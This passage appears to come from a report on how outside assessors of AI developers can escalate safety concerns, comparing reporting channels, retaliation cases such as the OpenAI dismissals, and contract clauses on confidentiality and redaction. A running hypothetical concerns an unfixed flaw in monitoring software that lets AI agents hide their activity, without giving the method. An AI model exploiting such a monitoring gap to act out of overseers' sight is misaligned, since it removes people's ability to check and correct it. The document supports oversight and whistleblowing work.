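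The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI cites, advises insiders generally to avoid internal reporting lines, especially where company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must serve the company's interests. AIWI adds that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US securities regulator, the SEC, involved people who had first reported internally. However, about 75% of the SEC's successful cases in 2021 also began with an internal report. Since most people report internally first, most of those who face retaliation will have done so too, and the figures cannot show how much of the danger comes from the choice of channel. Only the developer can repair the system, which also gives an assessor a reason to report there first that a witness to fraud may lack.

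### The assessor's own employer

For most assessors, the nearest person to tell outside the developer is a manager at their own organisation. The organisation usually has people who understand the finding, and it may already have seen the evidence. It can raise the matter in its own name so that no individual has to. It can also threaten to stop work or withhold a favourable conclusion, which has more influence than a complaint from one assessor.

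The weakness of raising a concern within the assessor's own organisation is that the organisation depends on the developer for access or fees. A director who is negotiating next year's agreement may sincerely come to believe that a concern can wait. Charnock and colleagues suggest, for a different reason, that staff who are not embedded with the developer should periodically review the findings. An assessor who thinks her own team has grown too comfortable could sensibly go to these reviewers first. A very small organisation may have no such staff, so a board member would have to do the job.

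### Public authorities

In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, opened the first official whistleblowing channel for AI. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose AI models, the broad models behind products such as chatbots. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains that this includes contractors and suppliers, and that people outside the EU can also use the tool. An assessor who learned of a problem while working at a developer should therefore qualify.

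The assessor can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets officials ask her questions without learning who she is. Three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need her consent before sharing anything that identifies her. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to report back within three months, or six at most. She needs reasonable grounds for her belief but not proof. AIWI, which gave some advice on drafting the channel's policies, thinks the design is strong but could not verify how well it works in practice.

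*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office gained the right to demand access to leading models on 2 August 2026 and has 36 people in its evaluation unit. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). A unit of that size cannot examine every developer closely, so a precise report from someone who has tested the system would help it a great deal. The AI Act mainly governs models that companies place on the European market, so it is legally uncertain how far it applies to a model that only the developer's staff use.

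An assessor could easily fill in the wrong form. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares the whistleblower tool with two complaint channels and finds that only the whistleblower tool allows anonymity. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* also excludes Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which set out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, so a complaint that such a company neglects a serious risk would be rejected.

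The clearest state-level route in the United States is in California. OpenAI tells its personnel that they can use the state Attorney General's hotline to report a breach of SB 53 or a potentially catastrophic safety problem. The Attorney General can sue a developer for penalties under that law. SB 53 also directs California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. This would include outside assessors, but a weakness that has not yet led to an incident would probably not qualify. Being able to use either route does not guarantee legal protection for doing so.

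Officials who receive such a report may struggle to judge it. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to good legislation, Ganz and Koch (2026) say that attorneys general and emergency offices need enough technical expertise to evaluate the reports they receive. Bullock and Arnold warned California in 2025 that, by default, nobody might be clearly responsible for processing a whistleblower's information and passing it to decision-makers. They proposed a secure government hotline or office for AI. Developers would also benefit, because officials with proper procedures are less likely to leak trade secrets.

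Members of Congress can question a company publicly, and a committee can compel testimony, but neither can order the company to fix a problem. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* describes a 2024 case in which OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint alleging that the company's severance and non-disclosure agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators. Senators then wrote to OpenAI about its safety testing, employment practices and public promises, and a spokesperson said the company had already made important changes to its departure process. A finding about a faulty monitoring system would need much more explanation than that complaint, which concerned contracts that any senator's office can read.

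### Independent advisers

An adviser cannot make a developer act, but can stop an assessor from making an irreversible mistake. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising any high-stakes concern, even internally. Its Contact Hub refers people to lawyers and support organisations, some of which are free. Psst, a nonprofit, supports whistleblowers in the technology industry. AIWI also runs Third Opinion, which lets people put questions anonymously to independent experts they help choose. They have to word their questions without revealing confidential information.

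Third Opinion was designed for company insiders who are unsure whether something is dangerous. An assessor is often already an expert, so a lawyer who can read her confidentiality agreement may be more useful to her. A second technical opinion would still help if the developer's engineers insist she has misunderstood their system, because it would show whether a competent colleague could share her belief.

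### What makes a channel credible

A channel deserves an assessor's trust if it meets six conditions. The people who run it must be independent of those she is complaining about, keep her identity confidential, have the authority to make someone act, and have the technical competence to judge whether she is right. They must also be able to store sensitive material, such as a working method of evading a monitor, without leaking it, and they must answer by a deadline. Ganz and Koch regard the belief that nothing will happen as the main deterrent to whistleblowers, and they want investigating bodies to follow the EU's limits of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give a substantive reply.

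The ratings below are judgements based on what each operator promises to do or can legally do. Few of these channels have a public record of handling a concern from an assessor.

| Channel | Independence | Confidentiality | Authority to act | Technical competence | Secure handling | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior safety officer | Weak | Weak | Partial | Strong | Strong | Only if agreed |
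| Board committee or trust | Partial | Partial | Partial to strong | Partial | Strong | Only if agreed |
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | For misconduct only |
| Assessor's own organisation | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong | Partial | Varies |
| EU AI Office tool | Strong | Strong | Strong, within the AI Act | Strong, but few staff | Strong | 7 days, then 3 to 6 months |
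| California Attorney General | Strong | Partial | Strong, within state law | Doubtful | Partial | None in SB 53 |
| Congress | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | None |
| Lawyer or AIWI | Strong | Strong | None | Varies | Strong if she withholds secrets | None |
| Press | Strong | Partial | None | Weak | Weak | None |

No channel does well on all six tests. People reached through a developer's internal channels can understand a flaw and fix it quickly, but they lack the independence of the slower external channels. The EU tool comes closest to passing every test, but its three-month reply time is still far too slow for a fault in software that is currently running.

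Confidentiality also protects assessors less than it protects employees. A company with thousands of staff may never work out which of them wrote an anonymous report. Only a few outsiders have access to any one developer's internal systems, and a detailed account of a flaw may point to the one person who tested it. An assessor should assume that the developer will guess her identity, and should not write the report on a laptop that the developer manages.

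### Taking Ruth's concern through the routes

Ruth starts with steps that are not whistleblowing. She sends the failed retest to the team that accepted her finding and asks for an answer within three working days. The same day, she tells her manager at the nonprofit, who asks its lawyer to read the agreement.

Suppose the three days pass without an answer. Her employer writes to the developer's senior safety officer, attaching the original finding, the tracking entry and both test results. The officer replies that a proper repair will take five weeks and that the model will stay in use in the meantime. Five weeks might be reasonable if the developer restricted the model's permissions or had people check its work until then. The officer proposes neither precaution, so the response is inadequate, and the nonprofit takes the matter to the board's safety committee.

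If the agreement gives the nonprofit no route to the board, Ruth could use the developer's whistleblowing line, provided it accepts reports from outsiders. This would be whistleblowing even though the information would stay inside the company. The line would also be the right place to start if the officer turned out to have closed the tracking entry. She should report the entry's contents and her test results, and let the investigators establish whether anyone lied.

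Daniel's transfer should be handled separately from the technical complaint. The safety committee doesn't need to know about it to judge whether the software is faulty, and mentioning him in the complaint would reveal that he helped Ruth. If he believes his manager punished him and wants to complain, an ethics or employment channel is a better place to do so. If he would rather not complain, Ruth should leave his name out.

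If the committee also accepts the five-week delay without precautions, Ruth's employer may decide it has done enough. Before going further alone, she should see a lawyer who does not work for the nonprofit, because its interests and hers will have diverged. The EU AI Office would be her best choice if the developer sells its models in Europe, since the office's staff could test what she tells them. If the closed entry contradicts a promise in the developer's safety framework, the California Attorney General has a clearer legal reason to act. She can describe the flaw from her own knowledge and tell officials where the records are so they can demand them, without copying the developer's files herself.

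She does not have to go through every step in every case. If agents were already exploiting the weakness, or someone had begun deleting logs, it would be a mistake to wait for a committee to meet. She could instead go to an authority and the developer's leadership on the same day.

### Going public

Public disclosure can influence people whom no official channel reaches. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Four days after the posts, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company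 to permanent outside evaluators, though the timing alone does not show that the posts led to the commitment.

Coxon, an employee, gave a general warning about a race between companies, which he could do without revealing how any particular system works. But an assessor's strongest evidence is usually a specific flaw. If Ruth published her method of hiding an agent's activity, attackers or an AI agent that read it online could use it before the developer fixed the flaw. She could not take the information back if she was wrong. Readers inside the company might work out that Daniel had helped her. Other developers might also decide that outsiders with deep access are a liability and give the next assessor less access.

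Public disclosure also carries the greatest legal risk. Ganz and Koch say that protecting it would be unprecedented in the United States, though they would like to see it protected at least where danger is imminent. Companies' assurances can sound broader than they are. The Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about external disclosure, giving journalists as one example of a recipient, and OpenAI answered that its policy fully protects such disclosure. Its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies, and its 2026 policy lists media leaks of confidential information as misconduct.

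There is still a serious case for speaking publicly. The developer's staff, its customers and strangers an agent might harm have an interest in knowing about a danger the company has accepted on their behalf. An assessor's silence can also mislead them. Charnock and colleagues warn that merely announcing a review may create a false sense of security, and the nonprofit's name would create one about the developer if its findings never came out.

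European law offers a sensible test for when to disclose a concern publicly, even for an assessor it does not protect. As OpenAI summarises it, the law may protect public disclosure in three situations. In the first, the person has already reported the matter internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time. In the second, she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. In the third, she reasonably believes that going to an authority would expose her to retaliation or lead to evidence being hidden or destroyed. An ordinary technical disagreement would not qualify, nor would impatience with a repair that is under way.

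An assessor who does meet the test should still publish only as much as the purpose requires. Ruth could state that the developer's monitoring has a serious weakness that remains unfixed, when she reported it, which level of management knew, and that staff are using a powerful model in the meantime. She would leave out the method and the names of junior staff. The developer could deny such a bare claim, and readers could not tell who was right, so she should first give the full evidence to a competent authority, whose officials could check the claim without anyone publishing the details of the flaw.

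## Retaliation against assessors and the staff who help them

Retaliation is harm done to a person or organisation because of a report. A developer cannot dismiss an assessor it does not employ, but it can harm her in other ways. Establishing retaliation requires showing that someone made a report or helped with one, that harm followed, and that the report caused the harm. Disputes are usually about the cause. If a developer ends an assessment because the assessor broke its security rules, that is not retaliation, even if she had criticised the company the day before.

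The harm also has to be more than trivial. In *Burlington Northern v. White*, a 2006 discrimination case, the US Supreme Court asked whether an employer's action might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining. The same question works for assessors. A whole organisation might keep quiet about a concern if reporting it could mean losing access to the only model worth testing, but not to avoid a minor inconvenience such as a worse desk.

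Retaliation can target the organisation that sent the assessor, the assessor herself, or the developer's staff who talked to her. The developer can directly harm its own staff and the assessor's organisation. The assessor's employer is more likely than the developer to punish her, and may do so to keep the developer happy.

### Pressure on the assessing organisation

The simplest way for a developer to retaliate is to stop inviting the assessor's organisation. Charnock and colleagues list "ad hoc" timing, at the developer's discretion, as one way to schedule an embedded assessment. Under that arrangement, a developer can end the relationship by not arranging another assessment. If the organisation is a commercial firm, it may also lose fees and any other business it does with the developer.

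A developer can also keep inviting the organisation but give it worse access. It might offer three days with a model instead of the previous three weeks, or take a fortnight to answer a request for logs. It might supply the public version of a model, which refuses dangerous requests, when the evaluator needs a version without refusals. An evaluator measuring biological knowledge would then get a low score without being able to tell how much of it came from refusals and how much from missing knowledge. This kind of retaliation is attractive to a developer because it makes the next report more reassuring.

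A developer could also use security rules to retaliate. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors and imposing cooling-off periods before they can take certain other jobs. These are sensible ways to protect trade secrets, but a developer that controls the vetting could deny clearance to an assessor who wrote a finding it disliked, and cite security as its reason for not explaining the decision.

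The best-documented examples of such pressure come from social media. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. The company cited users' privacy and its obligations under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission then wrote that the settlement did not require this. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hateful posts on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the nonprofit for its speech, and X appealed. A small organisation has to spend money and months of work defending itself even against a suit that fails.

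The recent record of AI developers is more encouraging. METR found serious gaps in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and by October Anthropic had brought METR back with a larger team. OpenAI invited METR's investigators to return twice in August, and METR published another assessment of the company three weeks after the dismissals described below. But both companies were under intense public scrutiny that autumn, and dropping a critical evaluator would have embarrassed them. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of what they would do under less scrutiny.

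### Carmen Segarra and the New York Fed

The best-known case of an assessor who says her own employer punished her comes from banking. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as an examiner in October 2011 and was placed at the investment bank Goldman Sachs to review its legal and compliance work. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. She says that Michael Silva, the official in charge of supervising Goldman, pressed her to change that conclusion and that she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She told the news organisation ProPublica that her superiors said they no longer trusted her judgement, and that security staff escorted her out.

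Segarra had bought a small recorder and taped about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released parts of the recordings in September 2014. In one, Silva discusses a transaction between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that he considered legal but "shady". After the examiners questioned Goldman about it, one of them worried that too critical a tone might discourage Goldman from telling them about such things in future. In another recording, Silva tries to persuade Segarra that Goldman does have a policy on conflicts, but she holds to her view.

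The tapes also partly support the New York Fed. A supervisor tells Segarra that some people found her to have "sharp elbows", which fits the New York Fed's statement that it bases personnel decisions on performance. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, and Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. The tapes are good evidence that her superiors disagreed with her finding and wanted it softened, but they do not establish why she lost her job.

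No court has decided that question either. Segarra sued in October 2013 under a federal statute that protects employees of bank regulators who provide information about a possible violation of "any law or regulation". Judge Ronnie Abrams dismissed the case in April 2014 without a trial. The judge held that the guidance Segarra said Goldman had failed to meet was an advisory letter, not a law or regulation, so the statute did not protect her finding. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. An assessor who reports that an AI developer has ignored good practice could lose a retaliation suit for the same reason if that practice has no legal force.

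The publicity had more effect than the lawsuit. The Federal Reserve Board announced reviews of whether examiners' dissenting views reached decision-makers, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, in November 2014. Two years later, the Board's inspector general reported that examiners' willingness to share their views still varied between regional Reserve Banks and between teams within them.

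Goldman could not have shut out the New York Fed the way an AI company can shut out a nonprofit evaluator, because bank examiners have a legal right of access. If Segarra's account is right, her superiors still gave in to the wish for a smooth relationship, so a legal right of access would not by itself protect assessors at AI companies.

Few of those assessors could safely record conversations as she did. New York allows people to record conversations they take part in, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. Dated notes and emails are a safer record.

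Ruth's employer probably wouldn't dismiss her. It could send someone else on the next visit, or decide that she is better suited to remote testing. Her director might sincerely call this a staffing change. According to a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, OpenAI's supplier code required suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies. That offers some protection against such treatment, but OpenAI would have to enforce the rule on behalf of someone who had criticised the company.

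### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had been involved in OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had also been METR's technical point of contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

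All three researchers had recently spoken in public about the dangers of AI. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) collected their posts from September. Balesni put the chance that AI could kill all humans above ten per cent. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang warned about the rush towards self-improving AI. Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked these posts to the dismissals.

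OpenAI's inquiry seems to have begun with an article that *The Information* published on 1 September about a technique behind the company's Astra model. The technique reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak of its designs and tried to trace the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. In September the security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The team found that some of them had been exchanging disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its model designs.

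OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October, saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust essential to its work. It did not say what the information was.

The three say they were given different reasons. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his account, in which he says he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he was told on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any and calls the stated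 grounds a pretext. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they had not.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied being the source for *The Information* and denied any impropriety in their dealings with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and they wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise to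 host outside evaluators. They also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing outside auditors' access.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff before the letter appeared. In it, the leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

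Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 29 October. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They also asked him to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and to say whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

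### What would decide between the accounts

OpenAI and the three researchers agree on little except that the researchers were dismissed. The company has not published a specific allegation, possibly because it wants to protect its secrets or expects a lawsuit. The researchers have not published the messages in question either, and they have an incentive to present their own conduct favourably.

OpenAI's account is more credible if its security team started from the article about Astra and traced it to these three people through records of who had opened which files than if the team chose them because of their contact with METR or their posts. The date and names on the document that opened the inquiry would help greatly to show which happened.

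The content of the chats with Greenblatt matters more than the deletion setting, since people use disappearing messages for privacy as well as concealment. The setting has destroyed evidence that might have cleared or incriminated those involved. Greenblatt could still give his own account, and investigators could compare the material Balesni shared with the originals to see whether he had removed the sensitive details.

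They would also need the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. Greenblatt worked on it under contract to METR and was entitled to see some of OpenAI's confidential records. Korbak might have been doing his job if he sent Greenblatt a message in August explaining those records, but a message in September about the design of Astra might have been a serious breach. The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Since METR's investigators worked from non-public records, the researchers presumably mean that they shared nothing without authorisation, so the dispute depends on what OpenAI had authorised.

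Wang's case should be the easiest to check. OpenAI's IT department should have a record of her request to remove the access, if she made one, and the mail system may show whether she opened the executive's messages after the recruiting ended.

Even with proof of a breach, OpenAI's motive would still be in question, because a company can discover a real violation and punish it only because the employee has become a nuisance. The test is how OpenAI treated others who did the same thing, such as engineers who used disappearing messages with outside friends or kept access they no longer needed. Dismissal looks selective if OpenAI usually gave them a warning, but if it usually dismissed them, the researchers' safety work probably didn't affect the decision.

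A lawsuit or a congressional committee could force OpenAI to produce these records, but a letter from twenty members of Congress cannot compel anyone to answer it. An investigator appointed by the board could work faster, provided the people who made the decision did not choose the investigator.

OpenAI had earlier dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi adds that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, but cautions that this is only Aschenbrenner's side. The two disputed cases suggest that OpenAI's staff have had trouble knowing what they may show to outsiders, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

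This uncertainty matters to assessors whichever side is right. OpenAI had chosen Korbak to talk to METR, and he says it dismissed him over how he did so. If OpenAI had good grounds, it could have told its remaining staff, in general terms, which conduct was unacceptable. Without such an explanation, cautious employees will assume that more is prohibited than actually is.

### The invitation that never comes

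Retaliation can be harder to identify when an assessing organisation loses access than when an employee is dismissed. A dismissal has a date, a meeting and usually a stated reason, while a loss of access may have none of these. The developer has not promised another visit, so no one there has to decide against one. The staff who would have arranged it may just be busy, or prefer an evaluator with different skills.

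A developer's failure to invite a critical evaluator back is only weak evidence of retaliation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a developer punishes critical evaluators. A developer that does so fails to invite a critic back 90% of the time, while one that does not still fails to do so 40% of the time, for ordinary reasons. If no invitation comes, the chance that the developer is punishing the critic rises from 20% to 36%, so an innocent explanation is still more likely. Dismissing an employee within a month of her raising a concern is stronger evidence. If a retaliating company would do this 20% of the time and any other company only 1% of the time, the chance of retaliation rises from 20% to 83%. In practice too, ordinary reasons for not renewing an assessment are common, and ordinary reasons for suddenly dismissing someone are much rarer.

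Statistics will not help much to prove retaliation against an assessor. A large employer has thousands of staff, so a court can compare how it treated those who complained with how it treated those who did not. Only a handful of organisations do deep assessments of AI developers, and each agreement is different. If one evaluator wrote a harsh report and lost access while another wrote a mild report and kept it, two cases would be too few to show that the harsh report was the reason.

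The organisation may also prefer not to find out what happened. Accusing the developer would make another invitation less likely and might worry other developers. The organisation's director therefore has good reason to accept a polite explanation. The individual assessor may be surer of what happened, but she has no access of her own to lose and so no obvious claim. How much a claimant has to prove and what she could win depend on the law that applies to her.

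The best evidence of retaliation is a change from what the developer had agreed to or usually did. METR's follow-up visit to Anthropic was only tentatively planned after March, so if Anthropic had let it lapse, nobody could have drawn a firm conclusion. Cancelling a scheduled visit the week after a critical draft would be far stronger evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments run continuously, which would mean that someone had to decide to end access. They also want developers to give reasons whenever they refuse an evaluator's request for information. Even without any such agreement, an assessing organisation can log what it asked for, what it received and how long each answer took, which would show whether answers slowed down in the week the draft findings arrived.

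### Silence during the assessment

Fear of retaliation can undermine an assessment even if no one retaliates. Staff who think retaliation is possible may answer only what the assessor asks and leave out related problems she doesn't know to ask about. They may also stop writing things down, which leaves no record that anyone had identified a risk. An assessor who hears no complaints may then conclude that staff have no concerns.

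The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". Wang said that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The researchers were in contact with people inside the company and could have known this, but they were also making a case against OpenAI, and no independent survey of its staff has tested the claim. It would not be surprising if it were true, because after an employer has asked to read colleagues' private messages with an outside researcher, even an innocent conversation with an assessor carries some risk.

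Signs of such fear appeared at OpenAI well before 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AI as capable as humans, and of the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. In June 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. Some of the signatories wrote that they feared retaliation, and six of the thirteen, all current or former OpenAI staff, withheld their names.

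Warnings from staff are often the information an assessor needs most. In their letter, the House Democrats cite a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. An assessor who heard this from the employees would know that there was a risk and that executives had been told about it. She would be unlikely to learn either from testing the model.

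Assessors censor themselves too. METR has admitted that concern about future access affected judgement calls in its report on OpenAI, and the examiner on Segarra's tapes worried about the tone of a question to a bank that was legally obliged to answer. This can happen in small steps. An assessor leaves an awkward question for the last day, then runs out of time. She writes "could be improved" where her notes have "does not work", and her editor, who wants to be fair to the developer, removes the example that made the problem vivid. Each choice is defensible and nobody has lied, but a reader of the report would not guess how worried she had been.

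The New York Fed knew about this kind of silence before it hired Segarra. In 2009 Dudley asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why the New York Fed's supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim found that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and too deferential to the banks they examined. In 2016 the Federal Reserve's inspector general still found examiners reluctant to speak.

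Ruth has not accused anyone of retaliating against Daniel, and his transfer may have been routine. She sends her next questions about the monitoring software to his replacement, who asks for them in writing and copies his manager into every reply. He answers promptly and accurately, but he does not mention that a second system has the same weakness, because she has not asked about it.

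## What the assessment contract should say

The agreement that lets Ruth into the developer's offices also governs what she may do with what she finds there. A clause meant to stop her selling a training method to a competitor can also stop her telling a regulator that managers ignored a danger. Charnock and colleagues want the parties to settle four matters before an assessment begins: access, security and the handling of information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. All four affect whether an assessor can report misconduct.

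### Confidentiality and its exceptions

Developers have good reason to ask for a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids sharing specified information. An embedded assessor sees methods that a rival could copy and weaknesses that an attacker could use. A court may also be able to compel disclosure of board minutes or incident reports once a developer has shared them with an outsider.

Charnock and colleagues list further controls that could accompany the agreement, such as bans on taking copies offsite and rules on how evaluators store, keep and delete their notes. These rules matter to anyone who later has to prove what she reported. Ruth's record of the failed retest is on a laptop that the developer manages, so she would lose the record if the developer revoked her login. Escrow, also on their list, would solve this because an independent custodian would hold a sealed copy of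 her notes, protecting them from both leaks and loss.

The agreement should name the people to whom an assessor may take a serious concern despite her promise of confidentiality: her employer, her lawyer, the people on the agreed escalation route, and public authorities with power over the matter. An exception only for disclosures "required by law" would cover a disclosure ordered by a court but not a report she chooses to make.

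Developers can fairly ask for notice when a court demands their documents, so they have time to seek a protective order. But if the duty also covered voluntary reports, Ruth would have to warn the company that she was about to report it. Charnock and colleagues recognise that such requirements could delay disclosures or discourage evaluators from making them. The agreement should therefore require notice only for compelled disclosure. To protect the developer's secrets, it can limit a voluntary report to what the recipient needs, and exclude model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and working methods of attack unless an authority asks for them and can store them safely.

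### Conclusions, redactions and the right to block a report

Editorial control is the assessor's right to decide what its report concludes. A developer has a fair interest in correcting errors and protecting secrets, and a short period to comment on the draft is enough for both. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further and sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets.

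Assessing organisations have tried to set common terms through the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. They wrote AEF-1, which METR (2025) describes as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. SecureBio, which helped to write it, has published the practices it follows in each of these areas. It controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to redact a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds material that would be dangerous to publish, and tells readers if any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

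Anthropic's terms for external assessors changed during the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed narrower limits for embedded evaluators, under which the developer could remove material that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. In October, Boero reported that Anthropic would have no veto over METR's conclusions, though EconoTimes noted that it could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

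| Arrangement | What the developer could remove | Could it block the report? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on four developers, February to March 2026 | Some supporting context | No, METR did not need approval |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement | Not openly, but it could remove nearly everything |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, older terms | Any part | Yes |
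| Amodei's proposal, September 2026 | Four kinds of sensitive material | No |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Any non-public information | No veto over conclusions |
| SecureBio's practices | Confidential business information | SecureBio controls the write-up |

Anthropic's redaction right in October, as METR summarised it, was broader than the one Amodei had proposed. METR published two reports under it on 5 November. In one, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research, a finding that a company with a veto might have been tempted to block.

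The other report, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, lost most of its best evidence to redactions. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a legitimate fear, and Amodei's narrower list would probably have allowed the redactions too, because "commercially sensitive" can describe almost anything a company knows about its own research. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

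A better redaction clause would require the developer to explain in writing, by a deadline, why it wants each passage removed, and would let a neutral expert settle disputes. The assessor would always be free to publish its conclusion, its degree of confidence, and whether important evidence was missing. The clause should apply only to publication, so that the developer's board and any authority the assessor takes a concern to can read the full text. Such a two-version arrangement has already been used. In March, METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly described what the company had removed.

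Some developers may also want an exit clause, which lets them block publication of the findings as long as the purpose and dates of the assessment become public. Charnock and colleagues accept that such a clause could persuade a nervous company to take part, but they recommend a guarantee that developers cannot block findings. A right to redact all non-public information can have the same effect as an exit clause, since a developer that used it fully would reduce the published report to little more than a notice that the assessment had happened.

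A right to postpone publication would answer the best argument for an exit clause, which is that a report might expose a flaw before the developer has repaired it. The developer could have, say, 30 days, and another 30 if the assessor agreed that a repair was under way. If a developer insists on a full exit clause, the assessor should at least be free to announce that the developer has used it. Otherwise readers cannot tell a blocked report from one that nobody planned to publish. Most readers who know that a developer blocked a report will suspect bad news, so the developer would have a reason to use the clause rarely.

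These publication terms don't help much with misconduct. Ruth's employer could state in its published report that the developer's redactions were material, and no reader would guess that somebody had marked an unrepaired flaw as fixed.

### Safe harbour

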